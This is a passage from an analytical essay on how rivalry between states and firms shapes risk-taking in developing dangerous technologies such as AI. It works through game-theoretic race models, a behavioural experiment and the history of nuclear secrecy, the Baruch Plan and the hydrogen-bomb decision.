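| Nuclear deterrence | Rivalry can stay intense | States avoid war but keep competing for better weapons |
| Trade | Rivalry falls, because each side gains from the other's growth | States feel less pressure to be first and have more to lose from a breach |
| Democracy | Rivalry falls, but only between democracies | Democracies worry less about one another's advances but still compete with other states |
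| Institutions | Rivalry falls if states trust the rules | States find it easier to agree on limits and inspections |
| American predominance | Rivalry stays low while the American lead is large | The leader can afford delay and its allies need fewer weapons, but challengers have reason to hurry |

The Cold War, with a long arms build-up but no direct war, looks most like what deterrence would produce. If deterrence is still the main reason for the peace, governments may feel little freedom to be cautious in developing transformative technologies, even while the peace lasts.

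Deterrence can also make some new technologies especially dangerous. 80,000 Hours warns that an AI system able to track or disable a rival's nuclear arsenal would be highly destabilising. A state that feared its rival would build such a system would have reason to seek one first, or to attack before the rival had it. Trade might raise the economic cost of attacking, but the state would still fear losing its ability to retaliate.

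A decline in American predominance could weaken restraint among allies as well as rivals. In the Atlantic Council survey, 85% of respondents expected at least one more country or territory to acquire nuclear weapons within ten years. Of those, 47% named South Korea and 37% named Japan, both of which rely on American protection. Amy Woolf, a nuclear weapons specialist who commented on the results, thinks the answers may reflect doubts about that protection as well as fear of the Chinese and North Korean arsenals. South Korea and Japan could probably build a bomb, and American protection gives them less reason to do so.

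## Why rivalry can make cutting corners rational

A government that dreads a disaster may still have good reason to risk one if it thinks losing to a rival would be almost as bad. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate this.

Two states are racing to build a dangerous technology. One of them values its own victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's victory at 1 − *e*. Enmity, *e*, is how much worse the state finds its rival's victory than its own. The state does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, and finds its rival's victory as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

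The state can be careful or hasty. A careful state never causes a disaster but wins only 40% of the time, so care is worth 0.4 + 0.6(1 − *e*), or 1 − 0.6*e*. Haste causes a disaster with probability *r*. If there is no disaster, the hasty state wins 70% of the time. Haste is therefore the better choice when

(1 − *r*)(1 − 0.3*e*) > 1 − 0.6*e*.

When *e* is 0.2, the state does better by rushing as long as the risk of disaster is below about 6%. The limit rises to 18% when *e* is 0.5 and to 43% when *e* is 1. The state fears the disaster equally in all three cases, and accepts more risk at higher values of *e* only because it minds losing more.

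The highest risk a state would accept also depends on how much haste improves its chance of winning. If haste raised that chance only from 40% to 45%, a state with an *e* of 0.5 would accept a risk of about 3% instead of 18%. Distrust of the rival's safety has the same effect as enmity. A state that sees a 20% chance of its rival's project ending in disaster should accept a 6% risk of its own, even if it does not otherwise mind who wins. Two friendly states might therefore race because each thinks it is the safer developer.

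The example leaves out war, but the risk of war can raise *e*, because losing a race matters more to a state that may have to fight the winner. Suppose that defeat would cost the state 0.2 if peace lasts and 0.9 if war follows. With a 10% chance of war, *e* averages 0.27 and the state should accept a 9% risk of disaster. With a 50% chance, *e* averages 0.55 and the acceptable risk more than doubles, to 20%. This assumes that a likelier war does not also make the state more afraid of the technology, as the competing claim says it would.

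### How careful each side will be

The example gives the state only two options and ignores how its rival responds. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the precipice*, let every competitor choose how careful to be while taking the others' choices into account. They had AI in mind, but the model would fit any race with a large prize for the winner. It works as follows:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and *μ*.
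2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

The values of winning, losing and disaster are the same as in the example above. A high *μ* means that skill matters much more than corner-cutting. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

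In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*. But lowering safety also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the one race in *n* that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). With two teams and both *μ* and *e* equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, 80% do.

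When every team knows every capability, only the gap between the best two, Δ, matters. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore discourage the runner-up from overtaking by setting its own safety at Δ/*e*. This allows complete safety when the leader is far ahead but requires it to abandon nearly all precautions when it has almost no lead.

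Putting numbers into the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues for two teams, with *μ* equal to 1, gives these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | *e* = 0.25 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 47% | 56% | 67% |
| Both capabilities | 23% | 42% | 67% |

In the model, risk never falls as enmity rises, and it is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, which would reduce enmity or the number of teams. Fewer teams usually means less danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

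The exact percentages deserve little weight, because luck matters more in real research than in the model. In the middle row of the table, the risk stays near one in three even as enmity falls almost to zero, which is hard to believe of teams that barely care who wins. This happens because the team with the highest score always wins in the model. Weakly motivated teams end up with almost identical scores, so a tiny cut in safety can decide the race.

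### Laggards and safer technology

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is over in a single step, so nobody can wait and learn. In standard investment theory, waiting is wise when the outcome of a decision is very uncertain. Tan argues in *The Suicide Region* that this advice fails when a rival may move first. Tan uses a model of such a race to explain why the United States and China are speeding up AI development even though both acknowledge that it could end in catastrophe.

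In Stafford and colleagues' model, two states gain knowledge of a technology over time, partly by luck. At each point, a state can build the technology or wait until it understands it better. If it builds, it can choose a powerful version or a weaker one that is less likely to cause a disaster for both states. More enmity never lowers the risk of disaster in this model, because the only reason to cut corners is to stop the rival winning.

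The effect of a capability gap between the two states depends on how hostile they are. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it will use the risky technology even while behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

A variation on the earlier example, with *e* set at 0.9, shows why. The original state, with a 40% chance of winning through care and 70% through haste, would accept up to a 37% risk of disaster. A laggard that could raise its chance of winning from 5% to 35% through haste would accept up to 65%, because care would almost certainly mean defeat. A laggard that could raise its chance only from 1% to 3% would accept up to 14%, because haste would hardly help it.

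In the race where both teams' capabilities are known, by contrast, the danger is greatest when the teams are level. The leader in that race knows exactly how much safety it must give up to make a gamble by the laggard pointless. A real government would have to guess, so a laggard that gambles seems the more realistic worry when hostility is high. But theory alone cannot show whether a large lead makes a particular race safer.

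Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. They call this risk compensation, as when drivers speed up because they are wearing seat belts. In the original example, a state with an *e* of 0.5 will not accept a risk above 18%. If haste carries a 20% risk, the state is careful and causes no disaster. If engineers then reduce that risk to 10%, haste becomes worthwhile, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 10%. A further reduction to 5% would make everyone safer. A state with an *e* of 1 would already have been hasty at 20%, so the first improvement halves the danger. Safety research may therefore backfire more easily between moderate rivals than between bitter ones, though the risk it creates is smaller than the one bitter rivals had already accepted.

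### When it helps to know a rival's progress

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) keep most of Armstrong and colleagues' set-up for two states but add luck. The state with the higher score is more likely to win, and a number *m*, which they call decisiveness, sets how much more likely. A lead of half a point gives a 62% chance of victory when *m* is 1 and more than 99% when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the older one.

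More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether it helps to know a rival's progress. If two states learn that they are far apart, the risk can fall because the laggard gives up and the leader can be careful, but if they learn that they are almost level, both cut corners. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main simulation, where *e* is 0.9, the first effect is stronger when *m* is below about 6 and the second is stronger above it, so openness reduces risk unless the race is very decisive. When *m* is 6, a lead of half a point, about a third of the whole range of capability, wins 95% of the time.

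They expect decisiveness to be low early in research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end. If so, governments should share information early and may have reason to stop later. Stopping would be difficult in practice because a rival would probably read sudden silence as a sign that success was near.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical cases fit their theory only loosely. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, partly because Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union only 4. The researchers argue that a credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after discovering its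 mistake.

Their example of a close public race is the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. President Eisenhower had not treated speed as a priority before then, and the United States launched its own satellite about four months later. This is good evidence that a rival's visible success makes a government hurry, but weaker evidence about how governments act when the danger is shared, because a failed satellite launch threatened few people outside the launch site.

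Two of their extensions apply more directly to great powers. In the first, the loser's project can cause a disaster too, as a pathogen laboratory could by leaking even if its programme never produced a useful weapon. Each state then takes less care, because its caution partly benefits its rival and cannot prevent a disaster on the other side. In the second, states differ in how much they mind a disaster. If one government minds less, it cuts more corners, and its more cautious rival responds by cutting some as well. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect autocracies to be less cautious, by analogy with evidence that democracies try harder to limit casualties in war.

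They also point out that enmity can come either from a state's dislike of its rival or from a technology so powerful that losing the race to almost anyone would be dangerous. Better relations reduce only the dislike, so even a long peace might leave much of the pressure to hurry if governments expected a technology to determine which states could defend themselves.

### Could both sides prefer to wait?

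People often compare technology races to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, gives the example of two states deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. Building costs 1, and a state that builds alone takes 2 from the other. Each state therefore does better by building, whether its rival builds (it loses 1 instead of 2) or holds back (it gains 1 instead of nothing). So both build, and each ends up 1 worse off than if neither had built.

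Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that whether a country should rush to build superintelligence may depend on what it expects its rival to do. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds the technology first, 60% if the other country does, and 10% if neither rushes. If you expect the rival to rush, it makes sense to rush too, because your own victory is safer and you prefer it. But if you expect the rival to wait, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and winning may not be worth that much.

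This would make the race a stag hunt. In that game, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a hare alone. A hunter should go for the stag only if he trusts the other to do the same. Both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what the players expect of each other. Carlsmith therefore worries about governments that assume their rivals will never cooperate, because acting on that assumption can give those rivals a reason not to.

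Whether the game is a stag hunt depends on the level of enmity, *e*. Carlsmith does not put values on the outcomes short of extinction, but they can be taken from the scale in the earlier example. Without a disaster, your own country's victory is worth 1 and the rival's is worth 1 − *e*. If a world in which both waited is worth halfway between the two, mutual caution is worth 0.9(1 − *e*/2), while rushing when the rival waits is worth 0.5. Caution is therefore better when the rival waits, as long as *e* is below about 0.89. Above that level, each side should rush whatever the other does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

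Enmity also raises the amount of trust that caution requires. With an *e* of 0.2, and equal chances of winning if both countries rush, a country should wait if it thinks its rival is at least 23% likely to wait too. That threshold rises to 46% with an *e* of 0.5 and 84% with an *e* of 0.8. Hostile governments usually trust each other less, so rivalry would make caution harder both by raising the trust required and by lowering the trust that exists. Carlsmith's reply still matters because it means that a believable promise to wait might be enough, without a treaty that punishes cheating.

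*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Developers are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another, gain a lot if they all cooperate, lose a lot if none of them does, lose little if others exploit their cooperation, and gain little by exploiting others. Carlsmith's figures strongly satisfy the condition about losing a lot if nobody cooperates. They fall well short of the condition about losing little if exploited, because a country that waits alone faces a 60% chance of extinction and, if it survives, a world run by its rival.

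### An experiment with 338 people

The discussion so far describes what rational competitors would do. To see how people behave, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited volunteers online and paired them to play rival technology companies. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and if they tied, they split the prize.

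The winner of the race could lose everything to a setback. The chance of this was the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. Players who lost the race faced no such risk.

The researchers had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often with a 90% maximum than with a 60% one, but players in both groups chose it 56% of the time from the second round onwards. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64%, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, which is small to moderate. A separate test of players' willingness to gamble did not predict their choices either.

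This may not show that people ignored the danger. A player whose opponent always chose Safe could win a nine-round race by choosing Unsafe once, which carried only a 10% chance of a setback even in the 90% group. Doing so was worth about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout and tying. The gain was large because a half-step lead won the whole prize, much as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' most decisive races.

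Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players imitated their opponents. In a simple version of their main analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. In the analysis they had planned in advance, the effect was smaller and fell slightly short of statistical significance.

The finding in the paper's title is less secure. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this was statistically significant only in the version of the analysis that accounted for each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, those further ahead were more likely to choose it again. The experiment therefore gives only weak support to the idea that players who fall behind take more risks.

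The experiment cannot show that rivalry causes risk-taking, because every group faced the same competition. Players also could not cause a disaster that hurt their opponent, so the experiment did not test whether people take more care when the danger is shared. The stakes were a few pounds, and officials who might be responsible for millions of deaths could behave very differently.

### Warnings that speed up a rival

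If competitors react to signs of each other's progress, even an attempt to reduce danger can speed up the race. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had found serious weaknesses in widely used software. The warning helped others repair their systems, but it also revealed to competitors what Anthropic had built. Ding (2026) models this problem in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* and notes that public records do not show whether the announcement changed the plans of OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors. But OpenAI has said it began work on a famous mathematics problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

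In the model, a laboratory finds proof of a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish a warning. Publishing has a downside, but the laboratory also benefits because others can then prevent accidents. A warning gives a rival laboratory reason to slow down, because the danger is real, but also reason to catch up, because the first laboratory is more likely to be advanced. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose if rivals try to catch up, so they withhold warnings more often.

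Ding illustrates this with invented numbers. Advanced laboratories find 70% of the dangers, and the rival will speed up only if it is at least 60% sure that a warning came from an advanced laboratory. With a moderate reward for publishing, 18% of the advanced laboratories that find a danger publish a warning, compared with 28% of the others. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. Accidents still become slightly less likely, because the repairs prevent more accidents than the faster race causes. With a larger reward, more laboratories publish, but the rival speeds up after every warning, and accidents become more likely than if nobody could publish.

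In this model, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk of an accident if the laboratory gets no outside reward for them. Publishing and the rival's pursuit both hurt the laboratory, so it publishes a warning only if it expects the repairs to prevent more harm than the pursuit will cause. This holds only if accidents hurt the laboratory wherever they happen. A company that cared only about its own customers might publish a warning that made the world less safe.

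Ding's best remedy is a confidential channel through which a laboratory can warn the people who need to make repairs without telling its rival. In his example, the rival responds to 61% of public warnings. Adding a confidential channel cuts that to about 8% and makes the reduction in accidents more than six times as large. Such a channel would be harder to arrange between great powers. If the danger threatens both countries, some of the people who need the warning work for the rival state, and a government that expects war may prefer to leave the rival's systems unrepaired.

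### How far the assumptions hold

These models treat each competitor as a single decision-maker, but a state contains companies, armed services and politicians, some of whom may gain from hurrying while other people bear most of the risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race among firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. As more firms join, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect the outcome to be bad on average. A catastrophe would hurt them whether they took part or not, so, as Dziuda told her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

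Peace would not end such a race, but a government could restrain the firms on its own territory. Carlsmith is more optimistic about that than about agreements between countries. International rivalry matters here mainly because it gives a government a reason not to regulate.

The models also assume that coming first brings a real advantage, but leaders act on the advantage they expect. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Vladimir Putin's 2017 claim that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and such exaggerated claims could themselves be dangerous.

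For cutting corners to be rational, care must also slow development. In the worked example, a state that could be careful without reducing its chance of winning would accept no risk, however much it hated its rival. Some precautions don't reduce that chance. Testing finds faults that would have stopped a weapon from working, and an army has its own reasons to avoid a pathogen that would infect its soldiers. But precautions against a very unlikely disaster rarely make a weapon work better, so the conflict between care and speed is probably sharpest for the rare, enormous dangers that matter most here. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when there are few competitors, giving each of them more resources can lower the risk of catastrophe, because they can invest in both speed and safety.

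The assumption most likely to be wrong is that everyone agrees about the danger. In the worked example, if two equally hostile states each have an *e* of 0.5, but one puts the risk from haste at 10% and the other at 30%, the first will hurry and the second will not. Carlsmith accepts that a government that sees no danger will rush whatever its rival does, and may not even want an agreement under which both slow down. Better relations would do little to change its mind, although evidence about the danger might. Its haste also gives a more worried rival a reason to rush, even if that rival would have waited for a cautious competitor.

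## The atomic and hydrogen bombs, 1939 to 1952

Disagreement about the danger also decided the outcome of the first attempt at restraint with nuclear weapons. In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split, or fission, when a neutron strikes it. If each fission released enough neutrons, they could split more nuclei in a chain reaction and perhaps cause an enormous explosion. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, thought scientists should assume the worst and keep their results secret. Enrico Fermi, an Italian refugee at Columbia University in New York, answered "Nuts!" because he thought a bomb was very unlikely.

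Szilard, Fermi and many of their colleagues faced a series of such choices over the next thirteen years, first as war approached, then during the war, and finally during a new rivalry with the Soviet Union. Their decisions are the fullest historical test of whether rivalry and war lead people to abandon caution.

### Keeping fission secret, 1939–40

Szilard had worried about a chain reaction for years. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's history based on the physicists' papers and later interviews, reports that Szilard proposed in 1935 that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with one another. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris, to warn him that bombs might be possible and that a request for secrecy might follow. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, but did not mention secrecy.

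By mid-March both teams had found that fission releases neutrons. The French published at once. The Columbia group sent its papers to the journal on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, but then asked it to delay publication. Fermi disliked the delay and agreed only because the majority wanted it.

On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists supported the plan, and a competing group in Washington promised to cooperate. Even Niels Bohr went along with it, though he doubted that anyone could build a bomb or keep the secret. About a week later Joliot replied that he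 would publish.

The French were as alarmed by Hitler as Weisskopf was, so Weart attributes their decision to publish to other reasons. Joliot believed in open science. He and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away and were more interested in nuclear power, and publishing first would help them raise money for it. They doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees, without a word from Fermi or Bohr. They also thought, with some justification, that the secret was already out. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery, finds that the possibility of a bomb was common knowledge in 1939, although few people thought hard about its consequences.

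On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and official research began in both countries. The approach of war had given Szilard a reason to seek restraint, but competition between laboratories, which would have existed even in peacetime, helped defeat his effort.

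The effort to withhold fission research succeeded a year later. Scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939, but American journals remained open. Szilard withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor. He then asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for slowing them down in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, eventually took Szilard's side. Later that year, German scientists measured carbon's neutron absorption incorrectly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Louis Turner of Princeton also withheld a paper that pointed toward plutonium, which was later used in the Nagasaki bomb.

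In June 1940, as the German army overran France, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Ernest Lawrence, who led nuclear research at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed this six months earlier, but that the United States was now "essentially on a war basis". Within weeks, the committee had stopped American journals from publishing sensitive papers on fission, about a year and a half before the country entered the war.

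The war was one of several differences between the two attempts. Breit promised that papers would eventually appear with their original dates and a tribute to their authors' public spirit, so scientists lost less by delaying publication. He also worked from inside the National Academy of Sciences, whereas Szilard had no job in 1939. Still, Lawrence's letter is direct evidence that the war changed the mind of at least one important physicist.

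But the war did not persuade these physicists to slow down. In 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein had prompted the American government to set up a committee on uranium, and Szilard kept pressing it to do more. He and his friends wanted to keep the bomb from Hitler and were hurrying to find out whether they could build one themselves. Their restraint was about who would have the knowledge, so it was compatible with racing to build a bomb.

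### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 the physicists designing the bomb found a possible safety reason to stop. Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, calculated that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough for its nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The energy released by fusion might then heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction until it had burned the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the theoretical work, travelled to Michigan to discuss the problem with Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientific leaders.

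Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Bethe said in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute" and would not have bothered Compton with it.

Compton took it more seriously, at least in his later telling. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that he had decided to go ahead only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million, according to Nautilus. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the limit as one in three million, which is about nine times stricter. Compton also said that accepting slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of humanity. In the race models' terms, his enmity was close to zero, since he thought even a Nazi victory far better than extinction.

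Whether three in a million is a cautious limit depends on which people one counts. The world had about 2.3 billion people, so the limit allows about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the Second World War caused on a typical day. The limit looks much less cautious if one also counts everyone who would never have been born.

The limit probably had little influence on the project. Buck published it fourteen years after the war, and nobody seems to have calculated a probability to compare with it. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts that Bethe later insisted ignition was "simply impossible" and not a matter of probability. He had been a little less definite just after the war, when he told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", according to Time.

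The physicists calculated an energy balance, which Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out in a 1946 report, LA-602. For the reaction to spread, fusion must heat each new region of air faster than the region loses energy, mainly as radiation from hot electrons. Where the three men were unsure, they chose the assumption that made ignition more likely. For example, they assumed that two nitrogen nuclei react whenever they collide with enough energy.

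The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, and were about 1.6 times as large at the worst point, above 100 billion degrees. No bomb then planned could have come close to producing that temperature in enough air. The smallest ball of air that could keep the reaction going had a radius of about 57 metres, and heating it would have taken the energy from fissioning some 1,500 tonnes of material, compared with about one kilogram fissioned in the first atomic bomb.

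The three physicists nevertheless recommended further work, because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. By then the United States had exploded several bombs. At the first test, in New Mexico in July 1945, the flash was so long and bright that James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

This episode is weaker evidence about restraint in wartime than its fame suggests. The physicists did stop to check whether the bomb could end the world, even though they were at war and believed Germany might be ahead. But they got the answer they hoped for, so they never had to choose between taking a real risk of that and giving Germany more time.

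### After the German threat, 1944–45

Many scientists had joined the project because they feared a German bomb, but work continued after that fear had gone. British scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany would not build a bomb in time, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They apparently made little effort to tell their American colleagues, who did not accept what they heard. In late 1944 an American intelligence mission in newly liberated Strasbourg found papers showing how little Germany had achieved. Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb, so the United States was no longer in a race from then on.

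Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left before Christmas 1944. He had wanted a bomb only to deter Hitler from using one. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, published in 1985, Rotblat describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat could not vouch for the exact words. Wellerstein (2012) warns in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* that the usual story of a departure on purely ethical grounds is too simple. Even so, Rotblat was reportedly the only scientist to leave Los Alamos for such reasons before the end of the war.

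Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory had less left to do, so they had more time to think about what would follow. On 11 June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) asked the government not to make a surprise attack on Japan. Its seven signatories, including Szilard, argued that the basic science was known everywhere, so the United States could keep its monopoly for only a few years. They expected an arms race to begin as soon as other countries learned of the bomb, unless governments agreed on international control, and they thought a surprise attack would destroy the trust such an agreement needed. They wanted the bomb demonstrated in an uninhabited place first, and asked officials to treat the decision as one of "long-range national policy rather than military expediency".

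*The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, traces the report to discussions about the advice officials were receiving. A panel of senior scientists, including Oppenheimer, Fermi and Compton, concluded that no demonstration was likely to end the war. Szilard also took his case to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. According to the Nuclear Museum, Byrnes refused to pass Szilard's memorandum to President Truman.

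The war with Japan best explains why the United States pressed on before August 1945. Officials were planning an invasion for that autumn, and a weapon that might make it unnecessary was worth having whether or not anyone else was building one. Some officials also had the Soviet Union in mind. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, record that Byrnes first hoped the bomb would strengthen his hand with the Soviets, and turned to cooperation in late 1945 after finding that it did not. But the war with Japan would probably have been reason enough on its own.

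Momentum better explains why the scientists continued. Los Alamos was rushing to finish the bomb in early 1945, and few people there asked whether they should go on. The physicist Richard Feynman later said that he had joined because of Germany and never reconsidered when Germany was beaten. Officials were under similar pressure to continue, since Groves had to justify a very large expenditure.

The United States kept making atomic bombs after Japan surrendered, slowly at first, and had 13 by the end of 1947. By then the Soviet Union was the only country they could plausibly have been meant for.

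The scientists in Chicago feared an arms race that had not yet begun. According to the competing claim, this kind of fear should produce restraint. It did lead the scientists to propose restraint, but the men with the power to adopt their proposal were fighting a war and gave that danger priority over one several years away.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

The following year the United States offered to give up its bombs in return for international control. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public electricity authority, published the first detailed plan in March 1946. Oppenheimer and a few other consultants had drafted it. A new United Nations authority would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. It would spread these plants among several countries, so no state would be far ahead if the arrangement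 broke down.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch made it tougher by demanding swift punishment for violators and no Security Council veto on atomic matters. Inspectors would first survey Soviet uranium and other resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

The Soviet proposal, which Andrei Gromyko presented a few days later, reversed the order. It required states to destroy all their atomic bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, and it kept the veto. In December, ten members of the United Nations commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended the plan's chances.

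Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. One cause was the order of the steps, since whichever side moved first would be exposed if the other then changed its mind. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its uranium and its scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

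Inspection raised a similar problem, and here the risk of war did the most direct damage. Inspectors thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have had to locate Soviet mines and plants. American war planners did not know where these were and struggled to choose targets. Several American generals wanted to attack before the Soviet Union had a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, once a pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten war. Knowing the locations of Soviet nuclear sites would have made a preventive strike much easier, so Soviet leaders had good reason to refuse inspection.

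But the plan also suffered because neither government feared an arms race enough. Most American officials believed their monopoly would last for many years. Groves compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile, and thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. American forces in Europe were shrinking, so the bomb looked like a cheap way to hold back the much larger Soviet army. Stalin seems not to have feared the bomb's effects very much, and after August 1945 he was fully committed to building his own. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

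According to Zaidi and Dafoe, better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Success might have required something as drastic as Stalin's death in 1945 or a much smaller conflict of interests in Europe and Asia. They have less evidence from the Soviet side, where historians have had fewer records, but Gromyko's recollection supports their conclusion.

They also find it remarkable that the proposal got as far as it did, since a government with a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world seriously discussed handing its factories to an international body. The memory of a terrible war and the fear of a worse one made the idea respectable, and the motive for restraint in 1946 was unusually strong. The proposal failed because the two countries distrusted each other too much for either to act on that motive safely.

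### Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Many scientists had predicted roughly this interval, but most officials had forgotten or never heard the prediction. The test also came at a bad time, within two years of the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia, the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, and the victory of Mao Zedong's forces in the Chinese civil war.

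Teller, Lawrence and several politicians wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". An ordinary atomic bomb gets its energy from fission. The Super would use a fission explosion to start fusion in a form of hydrogen, and its designers could make it as large as they liked by adding more of this cheap fuel. They expected it to be up to 1,000 times as powerful as the bombs used on Japan.

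The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Eight of the committee's nine members met on 29 and 30 October 1949. They thought a determined programme had "a better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years, but all eight opposed starting one (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

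Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the Super "might become a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce it. They thought that the United States, by renouncing it, could set an example that might limit the destructiveness of war. Fermi and the physicist I. I. Rabi called the Super "an evil thing considered in any light". They preferred to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, and thought that existing instruments could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

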